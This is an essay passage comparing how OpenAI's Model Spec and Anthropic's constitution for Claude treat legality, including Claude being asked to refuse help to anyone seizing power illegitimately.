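In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, included the rule that they "must not engage in illegal activity". OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), and its foundation is now faithfulness to what people intend, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. This resembles the structure O'Keefe and colleagues want, a loyal agent with limits its user can't remove, except that a company sets the limits.

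Anthropic has moved further from legal texts. In its 2023 constitution, it told Claude to prefer responses less associated with illegal activity, and took some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 version relies mostly on judgement, with a short list of things Claude must never do. Anthropic does address the fear of a government staffed by henchmen in this version, by asking Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed, and to refuse to help them, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

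The two approaches would differ if a leader took control of parliament and the courts and then legalised whatever they did next. An agent that only followed the law would have no reason to refuse to help. Claude is supposed to consider whether the leader gained power fairly and remains accountable, so it could still refuse. The public would then be relying on a company's model to judge which government is legitimate.
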